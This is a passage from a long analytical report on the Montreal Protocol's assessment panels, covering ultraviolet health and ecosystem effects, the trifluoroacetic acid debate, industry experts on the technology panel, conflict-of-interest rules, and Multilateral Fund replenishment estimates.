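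The rule assumes that clouds, haze and the height of the sun stay the same. The factor also depends on the kind of damage. For DNA damage it is about 2, so the same 10% loss of ozone raises the dose by 23%. Choosing an action spectrum for plants is difficult. The one Martyn Caldwell published in 1971, which researchers used for decades, also implies a factor of roughly 2. In 2003 Stephan Flint and Caldwell published another that gives more weight to longer wavelengths. Ozone barely affects those wavelengths, so this spectrum implies a much weaker response to ozone loss.

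### Skin, eyes and immunity

The evidence of harm is strongest for skin cancer. *A One Health Perspective on Cancer*, a review of environmental causes of cancer, describes the link between ultraviolet radiation and squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma and melanoma as well established. Population studies show that skin cancer rates among light-skinned people rise towards the equator, but they cannot show which wavelengths are responsible because people are exposed to all of them together. To identify the wavelengths, researchers used different lamps to induce tumours in hairless mice and adjusted the results for the way human skin transmits light.

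Comparisons between sunnier and less sunny places yield a second power rule, which relates UV dose to the incidence of skin cancer. The exponent is about 2.5 for squamous cell carcinoma and 1.4 for basal cell carcinoma. Combined with the first rule, a 10% loss of ozone would eventually raise the incidence of squamous cell carcinoma by (1/0.9)^(1.2 × 2.5), or 37%, and of basal cell carcinoma by about 19%. These figures apply to people who spend their whole lives under the thinner ozone layer and don't change their habits. Estimates for melanoma, the deadliest of the three, are less certain because researchers haven't agreed on an action spectrum for it in humans and because the timing of exposure seems to matter as well as the total.

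The evidence on cataract is more limited. In 1988 Hugh Taylor and colleagues reported on a study of 838 fishermen and other watermen on Chesapeake Bay in the United States. They estimated each man's lifetime dose from his work history and his use of hats and glasses. Doubling the dose was associated with a 60% higher risk of cortical cataract, which starts at the edge of the lens, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 164%. They found no link with nuclear cataract, which forms in the centre. Action spectra for cataract come from animal lenses.

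In experiments, ultraviolet radiation suppresses immune reactions in the skin of mice and human volunteers. It can reactivate cold sores, but it is much harder to show that it causes more infections across whole populations. Sunlight also helps the body make vitamin D, and multiple sclerosis is less common in sunny places, so it is uncertain whether the overall effect is harmful or beneficial.

### Crops, water, air and materials

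Early experiments on crops probably overestimated the harm because researchers grew the plants in greenhouses under UV-B lamps, with too little of the visible light and longer-wave ultraviolet that plants use to repair damage. Experiments with lamps over outdoor plots generally show smaller losses, around 3% of growth for a 10% rise in UV-B, partly because many plants produce compounds that absorb ultraviolet.

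The best-known field result for aquatic life is from 1990, when Raymond Smith and colleagues sampled phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of the marine food web, under the Antarctic ozone hole. They estimated that the hole cut production near the ice edge by at least 6–12% during their cruise. It is difficult to infer a loss of fish from this estimate. Small crustaceans called copepods eat phytoplankton. *Copepod Mortality due to Short‐Term Exposure to Natural Ultraviolet Radiation* names ice cover, water clarity and vertical mixing as influences on the ultraviolet dose, and notes that copepods at high latitudes have several defences.

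Climate change alters some of those influences. *Climate change impacts on ocean light in Arctic ecosystems* projected the UV-B reaching the surface of two Arctic seas up to 2100. Under very high greenhouse gas emissions, it fell by 0–10% relative to 1980–2000. Under moderate emissions, the change ranged from a 2% fall to an 8% rise. Loss of sea ice could easily change the underwater dose by more than that.

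The panel bases its conclusions about air quality on laboratory chemistry and models. UV-B splits ozone near the ground, and the fragments react with water vapour to form hydroxyl. Hydroxyl helps make smog, but it also removes methane and many other pollutants, so more UV-B can make the air worse in one place and cleaner in another. Researchers use weathering tests to study harm to materials. Ultraviolet radiation makes plastics brittle and breaks down lignin, the substance that stiffens wood. Manufacturers add stabilisers to slow this, so part of the harm is higher costs.

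### Worlds without the Protocol

"World avoided" studies simulate the atmosphere without the treaty's limits. In the best-known one, published in 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues assumed that emissions of ozone-depleting substances would grow by 3% a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

Scientists can partly check such results. In 2019, Richard McKenzie and colleagues compared ultraviolet measurements from sites with clean air against two models of the world avoided. In the models, the UV index at middle latitudes rose by about 20% from the early 1990s, while the measured peak values stayed almost constant. This is good evidence that the treaty prevented an increase, though the size of that increase is still a model estimate.

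Three studies also estimate how much skin cancer results from a given dose of ultraviolet radiation. Harry Slaper and colleagues at the Dutch public health institute published one in 1996, and Arjan van Dijk of the same institute led a global study in 2013. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated its own model in 2020.

| Study | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slaper and colleagues | United States and north-west Europe | Incidence quadruples by 2100 with no treaty and doubles under the original 1987 limits. Under the 1992 limits it peaks almost 10% higher, around 2060 |
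| Van Dijk and colleagues | World | 2 million fewer cases a year by 2030, a reduction of 14% |
| EPA | Americans born from 1890 to 2100 | 443 million fewer cases and 2.3 million fewer deaths over their lifetimes |

The figures look inconsistent mainly because they count different things. Van Dijk's figure is the number of cases in a single year, and it implies that about 12 million people would still get skin cancer that year. *A One Health Perspective on Cancer* gives what looks like the same figure but leaves out "a year". The EPA's figure counts cases among people born over more than two centuries, and much of the total probably comes from people born late in this century, when the modelled ozone layer is very thin. In 2015, an earlier version of the EPA's model gave 283 million cases, so the total is also sensitive to the inputs.

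The modellers generally assume that people would not have covered up or stayed indoors as the sun became more dangerous, and that governments would have let emissions grow for decades while cancer rates rose sharply. Both assumptions are unlikely, so the late-century figures are better read as a measure of the danger than as a forecast of what would have happened without the Protocol. The estimate for 2030 depends less on these assumptions. Slaper's comparison is the most useful for policy because it shows that the 1987 limits alone would have left a large and growing harm.

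Paul Young of Lancaster University and colleagues applied the method to plants in 2021. They let CFCs grow by 3% a year in a chemistry-climate model and fed the resulting climate and ultraviolet radiation into a model of vegetation and soils. Depending on how strongly UV-B was assumed to stunt growth, land ecosystems held 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by 2080–2099. That would have added 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and caused 0.5–1.0°C of warming, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves.

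The plants' response is the least reliable part of the estimate. The central assumption, about 3% less growth for each 10% rise in UV-B, agrees with the field experiments, but those mostly tested modest increases. In the model, ozone over the tropics falls by about 60% by 2100, which by the sunburn rule would roughly triple the UV dose. Nobody has grown a forest under such conditions, so it is unclear whether the plants would adapt or die, and the true figure could lie well outside the published range.

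### Trifluoroacetic acid

The panel also has to assess harm from the chemicals that the substitutes break down into. HFC-134a, for years the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners, forms trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) with a yield of about 7–20%. HFO-1234yf, its successor in new cars, turns almost entirely into TFA. Sulbaek Andersen, Wallington and colleagues evaluated the yields for the gases relevant to the Protocol and found that they depend on the structure of the original molecule and of the fragments it forms as it breaks down.

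HFO-1234yf and trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) have nearly the same molecular mass, so a tonne of the refrigerant produces about a tonne of the acid, compared with 0.08–0.22 tonnes from HFC-134a. But a tonne of HFO-1234yf causes less than a thousandth as much warming as a tonne of HFC-134a. It also breaks down within weeks instead of years, so more of the acid falls near the source. The University of Bristol announced evidence of this in July 2026 under the headline *Replacement ‘Climate-Friendly’ Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising Forever Chemical Pollution in Europe*, which Environmental News Network also carried.

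In its 2022 assessment, the panel wrote that TFA has no obvious breakdown route and might accumulate in some water bodies, but is unlikely to cause harm before 2100. In 2025, TEAP cited the panel's next full update, *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation* (Neale, Hylander and colleagues, 2025), for the same conclusion. When the parties discussed TEAP's report that July, European and Norwegian delegates asked for a precautionary approach instead, according to the trade press article *The EU, Norway Urge Precautionary Approach to TFA at 47th OEWG*.

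European regulators have since become more worried. In June 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction (Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*) and as persistent, mobile and toxic (Food Packaging Forum's *Perfluorinated Compounds* (2026)). In July the EU's food safety agency, EFSA (2026), lowered the safe level in the diet because of new evidence. The new limit is 0.014 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, about 3.5 times lower than before, and the concern is an effect on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone (The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA* (2026)).

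These findings do not directly contradict the panel. A classification describes what a chemical can do at some dose, whereas the panel judged the doses it expected. Under the new limit, a 70-kilogram adult could take in about 1 milligram a day. Two litres of water with 1 microgram of TFA per litre would supply 0.2% of that. But food adds to the total, some water contains much more, and concentrations are rising. The lower limit reduces the margin of safety on which the panel's conclusion depends.

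The critics' main argument is that the pollution can't be undone. Arp, Gredelj and colleagues argue in *Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA) as a Planetary Boundary Threat* that TFA is accumulating everywhere, largely in step with the use of fluorinated gases, and that its effects would be irreversible. If scientists discover a harmful level only after the water has reached it, a ban will come too late. This is a strong argument, and it resembles the one for acting early on CFCs. The evidence that TFA causes harm at present concentrations is much weaker.

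A ban on the refrigerants would also leave other sources of TFA in place, since some pesticides and pharmaceuticals form it too. The ban could also harm the ozone layer. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warned in May 2026 that losing 2BTP, a halon replacement that also forms TFA, could prolong the use of halons for a very long time.

The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) objects to treating all PFAS alike. In its *Summary of Progress and emerging issues* (2025), the panel counted nearly a third of the gases controlled under the Protocol as PFAS under at least one of three common definitions, and argued that the group is too varied for general statements about harm. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether TFA is harmful. The two sides do talk to each other. Hans Peter Arp, a leading critic, organised a conference session on TFA in 2026 with Mark Hanson, who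 co-wrote the panel's update (Arp, Joudan and colleagues, *Trifluoroacetic Acid in the Environment*, 2026).

### How the panel works, and what it has changed

The EEAP's members write the chapters with some outside co-authors and review one another's drafts. *EEAP 2022*, an account on a fluorocarbon industry website, counts fifty co-authors in the 2022 round. The 2026 assessment has ten chapters on subjects ranging from human health to the fate of plastic, including one on stratospheric aerosol injection. Under the panel's timetable, outside reviewers received the drafts in May 2026 and returned their comments in June, and invited reviewers joined the members for two days in September.

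The chemicals agency's committee gave its opinion on TFA in June and EFSA lowered its limit for TFA in July, after most of the outside review. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, TEAP told the parties in July that it was working with the other two panels on TFA and that they were considering all the available evidence on its toxicity. The authors could still revise the chapters until December, but fewer outsiders will have checked what they wrote about the newest evidence.

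It is hard to find a treaty decision that depended on one of the panel's findings. Skin cancer was central to the case for the Protocol in the 1980s, and the EPA's estimates of avoided deaths made the benefits look far larger than the costs, but that work predated the panel. After the parties decided to phase out CFCs, a better estimate of cancer cases gave them another reason to continue but did not help them choose which chemical to cut next or what to replace it with. None of the outcomes that the Ozone Secretariat highlighted from the November 2026 MOP concerned TFA or the effects of ultraviolet radiation.

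Nitrous oxide is a test of whether an estimate of harm can put a new control on the agenda. In November 2025 the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel told the parties that strong cuts in nitrous oxide emissions could avoid a 2–10% increase in skin cancers by 2080–2090, depending on latitude, and 0.2–0.8% of cataract cases. Lesotho may have drawn encouragement from these estimates for its short-lived proposal of July 2026, but they have not led to even a formal request for a study.

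The panel probably has more influence over the choice of substitutes. Its conclusion on TFA made it easier for TEAP to treat HFO-1234yf and similar gases as acceptable, and a different conclusion would strengthen the case for alternatives such as carbon dioxide and propane. But the European Commission will rely on the EU's own agencies when it decides whether to propose restrictions, and some companies told TEAP they were already delaying investments because of possible bans. A European restriction could therefore change which refrigerants manufacturers develop for the rest of the world, even if the EEAP repeats in its 2026 assessment that harm from TFA is unlikely.

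## Industry experts on the technology panel

Most members of the SAP and the EEAP work for universities or government laboratories. TEAP's committees also include employees of companies that make or use the controlled chemicals, and consultants to those companies. When a committee tells governments that factories can do without a certain refrigerant, some of its members may gain or lose money as a result.

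### What officials could not judge alone

In 1979 two studies estimated how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the limit at 25% whatever the price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50%. Edward Parson recalls both studies in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that expert opinion varied widely at the time, but those who believed in deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims. The United States ended CFC production for almost all uses in 1996.

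The 1979 studies failed even though they consulted industry. Both relied on surveys and interviews with companies, and the Academy's committee included a few company experts. But a finding that cuts were impractical would have helped those companies avoid regulation. By late 1988, when the technology panel began to form, the Protocol already required a 50% cut. The US government had banned CFCs from most spray cans, the easiest large use to replace, ten years earlier, so American companies had to meet the cut by finding substitutes for the CFCs used for refrigerators, foams and circuit boards. Governments were already talking about tighter limits.

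### The search for engineers

Stephen Andersen, an EPA official, did much of the recruiting. From 1988 he and several colleagues ran a "global talent search" for engineers, scientists and leaders in business, government and campaign groups (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015, *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*). According to a biographical note by Andersen and Sherman, he was a senior manager at the EPA while serving as founding co-chair of TEAP and its solvents committee.

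The organisers worked in a hurry and with little political supervision, so they could choose whom to invite. They set up a committee for each main use of the chemicals and filled the committees mostly with people from companies that used the chemicals. The other members came from trade associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. At first the organisers excluded companies that produced CFCs, because negotiators distrusted those companies after years of obstruction. The exclusion was contentious, and the organisers reversed it in 1990, after the first assessment. The panel's final report, UNEP's *Technical Progress on Protecting the Ozone Layer*, relied mainly on what the committees had written.

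Good engineers' time is expensive, and companies do not normally lend it to people drafting limits on their business, but Parson gives several reasons why they did so here. The most important was that they needed help. A committee brought together more specialists on one problem than even the largest company employed, and it protected competitors from antitrust law while they talked. Members also learned early which uses would be easy to convert, which helped their companies guess where the limits might tighten next and what they could sell to others that had to convert. The engineers gained the respect of their counterparts at rival firms, with whom they would rarely have worked otherwise.

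### How electronics firms gave up CFC-113

Manufacturers use flux, a chemical that strips oxide from metal, to make solder stick to a circuit board. The residue can corrode the board or let current leak, so in the 1980s they usually washed it off with CFC-113. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) explained in a newspaper column that CFC solvents were cheap, effective, non-toxic and non-flammable, and evaporated without leaving a trace. American companies used 134 million pounds (about 61,000 tonnes) of CFC-113 for cleaning in 1986, about 70% of it on electronics, according to the EPA's *U.S. Solvent Cleaning Industry and the Transition to Non Ozone Depleting Substances* (2004).

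Some companies were willing to discuss alternatives before the treaty existed. In *Workshop on Cleaning Alternatives to CFC-113 in the Electronics Industry* (1987), a note written six weeks before governments signed the Protocol, an AT&T employee saw no difficulty in discussing cleaning technology in general while keeping the company's own processes secret. AT&T later worked with the EPA and Northern Telecom, a Canadian competitor, to test 40 fluxes and 14 hydrocarbon cleaners for effectiveness, toxicity, flammability and environmental effects.

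The joint tests led to the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection (ICOLP). Nine companies announced it on 10 October 1989, together with a formal agreement to work with the EPA. *News focus*, a notice in the Journal of the Air and Waste Management Association, lists them as AT&T, Boeing, Digital Equipment, Ford, General Electric, Honeywell, Motorola, Northern Telecom and Texas Instruments. At about the same time, the UN's technology panel was publishing its first advice, including UNEP's *Electronics Cleaning, Degreasing, and Dry Cleaning Solvents Technical Options Report* (1989).

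The two efforts overlapped. Andersen co-chaired the UN's solvents committee, and his name also appears with those of the ICOLP technical committee on a manual by Thome, Allen and colleagues, *Conservation and Recycling Practices for CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform*. Companies' factory experience could therefore reach the UN committee quickly. The drawback was that Andersen had helped to promote the substitutes his committee assessed for governments.

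By September 1991 ICOLP had 17 members, each paying $25,000 a year. They ran a database that users could reach from 750 cities in 35 countries, and sent technical missions to Brazil, Mexico, China and the Soviet Union. Digital Equipment and Northern Telecom gave away cleaning methods they had developed. They told Meadows that their business was electronics, not solvents, and that the environmental benefit far exceeded any profit from selling the methods. The members also thought it important that none of them made CFCs, which left them free to judge the alternatives objectively.

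AT&T aimed to halve its use of CFCs by 1991 and end it by 1994. The first half was fairly easy. The solvent was so cheap that the company had been washing some boards more often than necessary, and it saved money when it stopped. The rest was harder because the right cleaner depended on each board's metals, soldering temperature and impurities, and engineers sometimes had to redesign the board. Brad Allenby of AT&T also complained of an "absolute paranoia about liability" among ICOLP's members. Staff cuts left some of the engineers doing ICOLP's work on top of their normal jobs, and the members had difficulty transferring the methods to developing countries.

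Military customers were another obstacle. According to CPEO, an organisation that follows pollution from military sites, military specifications also set the standard for much of civilian industry and kept CFC-113 in use. Of the 100 American plants that reported the largest CFC-113 emissions in 1989, 26 belonged to major defence contractors and three made nuclear weapons. A company could not change its process for military work until its customer accepted the result. Andersen was also the EPA's liaison to the Department of Defense, which probably helped.

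In January 1992 Northern Telecom announced that it had stopped using CFCs as solvents at all 42 of its facilities, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Companies Can Meet Quicker Deadline for Protecting Ozone*. Other American companies followed quickly, according to EPA figures. Methyl chloroform, the other main solvent, also destroys ozone, and HCFC-141b was a temporary substitute for both.

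| Year | CFC-113, million pounds | Methyl chloroform, million pounds | HCFC-141b, million pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 134 | 407 | – |
| 1989 | 112 | 262 | – |
| 1991 | 83.8 | 239 | – |
| 1992 | 46.8 | 228 | 6.8 |
| 1993 | 9.4 | 133 | 7.2 |
| 1995 | 3.3 | 20.4 | 33.3 |

The use of CFC-113 fell by only a quarter in the first two years after the nine companies founded ICOLP, then by 89% in the next two. Some delay would make sense if engineers first had to test processes and redesign boards. But the January 1996 ban on production was also getting closer, and the figures can't separate the effect of good advice from that of the deadline. Some users also prepared for the ban by stockpiling CFC-113, and by 1996 they had 53 million pounds of it, more than 16 times what the industry had used in 1995.

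The most successful replacement for cleaning solvents in electronics was "no-clean" flux, which leaves so little residue that manufacturers who switched to it no longer had to wash the boards. EPA and ICOLP wrote a manual on the method. A chemical company would have had little reason to recommend it, since it requires no cleaning fluid, which shows why the organisers wanted solvent users on the committees.

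The results were less impressive for other kinds of cleaning. Companies that cleaned precision parts generally preferred another solvent, and many adopted HCFCs or HFCs. HCFC-141b has a treaty ODP of 0.11, slightly higher than the 0.1 of methyl chloroform, which it often replaced. Weighted by ODP, American use of ozone-depleting solvents fell 94% between 1986 and 1995, from about 150 million pounds to about 8 million, and HCFC-141b made up over 40% of what was left.

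### Self-interest, dedication and friendship

The solvent case fits Parson's account well. He names three conditions under which a committee of industry experts can give good advice. The problem has to be too hard for one company but narrow enough for a group to solve. Members need enough shared expertise to catch each other's exaggerations, and different enough interests to want to. They must also gain something from the work, but not so much that they spend their time manoeuvring against each other.

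He writes that the best experts stayed away and the reports were weak when members thought they could still block a control. Members withheld information when a judgment could decide whether a particular company's product succeeded or failed. The disputes over methyl bromide suggest that farming interests could cause similar trouble.

Parson also points out that these committees changed what they were assessing. Members who had solved a problem persuaded others in their industries to copy them, so companies often cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals faster than the treaty required. TEAP's accuracy is hard to measure because, unlike predictions of ozone loss, its forecasts of what industry could do may have helped bring about the changes they predicted.

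In *Lessons from the stratospheric ozone layer protection for climate*, Andersen (2015) puts more weight on character, crediting professional confidence and sacrifice, and leaders in industry and government who realised that life on Earth was in danger. He knew the people involved, which makes his view more credible, but he also helped to run the project he describes. The two explanations can both be right, since an engineer may have worked evenings out of conviction while the employer paid for the flights because it needed a new solvent.

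In *Ozone Connections* (2002), the sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman treat these experts as a network that spanned countries, companies and governments. They combined years of field work with surveys, interviews and network analysis, in which a researcher typically asks each person whom they know or work with and maps the answers. Such a map can show who connects groups that would otherwise have little contact. Canan and Reichman concluded that informal relationships among the experts contributed to the treaty's success, along with intense diplomacy and advocacy by scientists.

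That seems likely, since rivals share more with people they trust. But a study of one successful treaty can't show how much the friendships mattered, because there is no similar treaty without them for comparison. The success may also have created some of the friendships. And Canan and Reichman were fairly close to their subject. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP when governments negotiated the Protocol, wrote their book's foreword, and they later published with Andersen.

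Close networks have a drawback that enthusiastic accounts tend to omit. People who have worked together for twenty years may be slow to challenge one another, and a newcomer has to win their trust before raising an awkward question.

### Company scientists and the atmosphere

Industry has also had a small part in the SAP. Mack McFarland of DuPont, who sat on the Ozone Trends Panel in the 1980s, contributed to the chapter for policymakers in the SAP's 2010 report, and Timothy Wallington of Ford was one of its co-authors. McFarland also did research with members of the panels. In 2009 he worked with Guus Velders, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, and David Fahey, John Daniel and Andersen to project how much HFC emissions would grow. He was still publishing with some of them twelve years later, as a co-author of *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues,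 2021).

DuPont had a stake in the 2009 projection because it was developing a refrigerant to replace the HFC used in car air conditioners, and limits on HFCs would create a market for it. The risk of bias was still lower than on a TEAP committee, because the paper gave its assumptions and any competent modeller could repeat the calculation. Outsiders can measure the gases in the air, but they can't easily check an engineer's statement that a compressor will wear out too quickly with a new refrigerant.

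### Who sits on the committees now

TEAP's members must publish declarations of their interests. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members* contains the declarations of the refrigeration committee's members, nearly all signed in early 2026. The committee had 42 members, including its four co-chairs, and their main affiliations were roughly as follows.

| Main affiliation | Members |
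|---|---|
| Companies and trade bodies | 17 |
| Universities and research institutes | 11 |
| Consultants | 10 |
| Other organisations | 4 |

The last row consists of two non-profit groups, the International Institute of Refrigeration and the EPA. Most of the company employees work for equipment makers such as Carrier, Trane, Haier and Danfoss. Chemours and Orbia, which sell refrigerants, have one member each. Users of the chemicals therefore outnumber producers, as they did in the 1990s.

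The table understates the links to industry, because many of the consultants and academics also have company clients. One Danish consultant owns about $55,000 of shares in Danfoss and has long-term contracts with Danfoss, Daikin and Chemours. A professor in Guangzhou advises Midea and other Chinese manufacturers on alternatives to HCFCs and HFCs. The total rises to about 28 of the 42, or two-thirds, if it includes everyone who declares company clients, research money from companies or travel paid for by trade bodies.

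Daikin, Danfoss and Carrier pay the expenses of the members they employ. Two industry associations jointly cover the travel of a co-chair who works as a consultant. The Ozone Secretariat pays for most members from developing countries, even when they work for large companies like Haier. The Chemours employee declared her employer's interest but left the line about funding blank.

Other committees have similar ties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Fire Suppression TOC Members* lists Daniel Verdonik, a co-chair who works for the consulting firm Jensen Hughes. The US government and the Halon Alternatives Research Corporation, a non-profit industry coalition, fund his participation. He names the coalition's recent contributors, among them Chemours, two fire protection companies, and the Alaskan businesses of the oil companies BP and ConocoPhillips. He also advises the US government on halon policy.

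The Medical and Chemical TOC has three co-chairs, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. One is a manager at AGC, a Japanese producer of HCFCs and HFCs, another works unpaid for the Chinese association whose member companies make ODSs, HFCs and their alternatives, and the third is an independent consultant. The committee needs people who know how chemical plants operate, but two of its co-chairs come from the industry whose feedstock leaks turned out to be larger than earlier estimates.

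Companies also provide meeting rooms, as Danfoss and Midea did for the refrigeration committee in 2025. In 2024, the foams committee met free of charge at the Brussels office of a trade association for makers of foam ingredients. Under TEAP's code of conduct, members should not accept "significant" hospitality from organisations likely to have dealings with the panel. Whether a free conference room counts is debatable, and there is no sign that it influenced anyone's judgment. But the parties could remove an obvious reason for suspicion by paying for the rooms themselves, which would cost very little. According to Ozone Secretariat figures, the venue and catering for the refrigeration committee's meetings cost about $7,600 in Luxor in 2022 and about $5,300 in Paris in 2023.

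### The rules on conflicts of interest

The parties adopted the present rules in 2012, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. All members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from the government that nominated them, their employer or anyone else. This rule is hard to enforce when the employer pays for a member's travel and decides on their promotion.

Each year members must declare their jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and research grants, and who pays for their work on the panel. They must also declare the interests of their partners and dependants, and report any important change within 30 days.

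A member may withhold some information about their interests to protect national security, a court case, future patent rights or confidential business information. Members who do this must say so and take no part in discussions or decisions on related topics. In their most recent forms on the Secretariat's page, all members of the refrigeration committee declared that they had withheld nothing. The disclosure rule does not cover technical knowledge, so an engineer who knows that their company is about to launch a better refrigerant, and keeps quiet while the committee decides that none exists, has not broken it.

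The guidelines define a conflict of interest as a current interest that a reasonable person would see as significantly impairing the member's objectivity or giving someone an unfair advantage. The appearance of either also counts. A strong opinion is not a conflict, and the committees are supposed to include people who disagree. This is sensible because a rule against opinions would exclude most people who know the subject, including those who campaign for propane or carbon dioxide as refrigerants.

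Past interests don't count if they have expired and can no longer affect the work. One example is Adam Chattaway, the fire suppression expert who briefed the parties on halon in July 2026. His declaration for 2025, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, describes him as a full-time employee of Collins Aerospace, which makes fire suppression systems for aircraft and paid for his participation. A year later he had retired and declared no relevant position, though he presumably still had his knowledge of the industry and his friends in it.

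If a possible conflict of interest arises, the member and the co-chairs first try to resolve it by discussing it. They can bring in a mediator or ask for help from an advisory body made up of the co-chairs of the OEWG and the president of the MOP's bureau. If that fails, TEAP can recuse one of its own members, or exclude them from a defined piece of work, by a three-fourths vote in which that member does not vote. The co-chairs of a technical committee can recuse an ordinary committee member, who may appeal to TEAP.

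The threshold for recusal is high. TEAP had 22 members in 2026, including its co-chairs, so 16 of the other 21 would have to vote to recuse a member, and six could prevent it. Dismissing a member altogether takes only 15 votes, a two-thirds majority, although the member may appeal to the parties. Panel members depend on each other's goodwill, so they are unlikely to use either power often.

The rules also conflict with one reason companies took part. Members may not knowingly benefit from non-public information they learn on the panel, yet Parson lists early commercial information among the attractions of taking part in the 1990s. Members who work on one substitute are unlikely to forget what other experts said on the panel about a competing one.

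The forms contain inconsistencies. The Chemours employee declared a proprietary interest because her company develops refrigerants, whereas the Orbia employee, in a similar position, declared none. A Carrier executive answered that they held no shares in an interested company, then listed Carrier stock under "other interests". That form had expired at the end of 2025 but was still on the page. These inconsistencies suggest that nobody checks the forms closely. They do not suggest an attempt to hide anything, since the information is public.

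### Whether to exclude interested experts

Andreas Schäffer and colleagues argue for stricter rules in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (2023), written as governments were planning a new UN panel on those subjects. They describe how companies have cast doubt on evidence that threatened their sales. They also reject the claim that the chemical industry must take part in the panel's work because it holds the data, since a company can hand over its data without helping to write the conclusions. They want an independent auditor to check who takes part and whether the assessments present the evidence fairly.

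This argument is convincing for judgments about harm. A university toxicologist can read a company's animal studies and decide whether a chemical damages the liver. The company's own view adds little, and the company has a motive to play down the result. The Montreal Protocol's panels already mostly separate industry experts from judgments about harm, since the EEAP judges the harm from substances such as trifluoroacetic acid, while industry experts work mainly under TEAP.

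Much of the knowledge needed to judge feasibility isn't in any file that a company could hand over. For example, the people who know whether a no-clean flux produces reliable circuit boards are those who have used it over thousands of production runs. They also know which questions to ask about a competitor's claims. The outsiders who studied CFCs in 1979 had plenty of information from industry but could not tell which parts were wrong.

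As a compromise, TEAP could hear company engineers as witnesses and have academics, officials and retired engineers write the report. Its rules already allow outsiders to present information to a committee and, if necessary, to speak to it. But without the members who have links to companies, the refrigeration committee would shrink from 42 to about 14, and few of those left would have recent experience of running a factory. The committee would also lose the arguments between competitors that Parson considers its best protection against bias.

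Competitors' willingness to expose each other's false claims doesn't protect the panel against a false claim that helps them all, because none of them has a reason to dispute it. If every company on a committee would prefer a slower timetable, the members may sincerely agree on one without dispute. In the 1990s, the makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the users feared one that was too fast. The parties can't assume that companies' interests will conflict in this way on every request, particularly when the same company makes both the old product and the new one.

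The case for keeping industry experts is therefore strongest where a limit is already in force, the companies disagree about the solution, and people with no stake are present to notice if the companies agree too easily. Schäffer's auditor would be useful even then, because TEAP's advisory body on conflicts consists of busy diplomats who meet only when somebody raises a problem. An auditor working a few weeks a year could at least make sure that the declarations of interest were complete and up to date.

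## How the technology panel judges what is feasible

Most of TEAP's work is answering questions from the parties. The largest question in 2026 was how much money the Multilateral Fund would need in 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply with the treaty. The parties asked it in November 2025 and made their decision a year later. In between, TEAP took the question through every stage of its procedure.

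### From a question to a decision

The parties gave TEAP detailed instructions. It had to start from the cuts that Article 5 parties must make, work independently of the Fund's own business plan, and use a range of costs from past projects as well as the official cost limits. These instructions partly determined its estimates. When the United States asked in July why the estimates started from each country's official baseline instead of its actual consumption, TEAP replied that the instructions required it, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

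The question involved every sector, so TEAP gave it to a task force of 18 people, including three independent consultants from Brazil, Grenada and Uganda. They worked mostly online, met the Fund's staff in Montreal in February, and sent a draft to the full panel in April. Under the terms of reference published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, TEAP can comment on a task force's report but must forward it unchanged, except for corrections of fact or language that the task force's co-chairs agree to. The same rule applies to committee reports, so a refrigeration expert on the panel can't overrule the fumigation experts.

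The result was TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), which gave these estimates in millions of dollars:

| Purpose | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing out HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Phasing down HFCs | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| National ozone offices and the Fund's running costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282–1,361 | 1,672–1,755 |

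For HCFCs, the low estimate is based on what past projects cost per kilogram, and the high one on the Fund's cost guidelines. For HFCs, the range within each column depends on whether small manufacturers get more money per kilogram. The columns differ almost entirely in timing. At the high end the Fund would pay early, and at the low end it would spread the payments out, but over 2027–2035 both schedules come to about $2.3–2.5 billion for HFC consumption. The timing of donors' payments therefore accounts for roughly $270 million of the $473 million gap between the lowest and highest totals, and the cost of the work accounts for the rest.

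At the OEWG in July, Australia and the United States said that the previous round of funding had far exceeded what developing countries needed. A smaller group of delegates spent several days questioning the task force and agreed on a list of further work, the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*. The list included a low-end scenario for the donors, based on the latest reported consumption and a more realistic assumption about ratification, and high-end scenarios for developing countries, with more money for countries that use very little of the chemicals and for recovering and recycling refrigerants.

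The supplement was due in September. By the time the parties met in Kigali in November, TEAP's range was $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), about 4% lower at each end than in May. The parties then agreed on $695 million. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $360 million of this was new money. In cash terms, the $360 million is the smallest new contribution since the Fund's first three years, 1991–1993.

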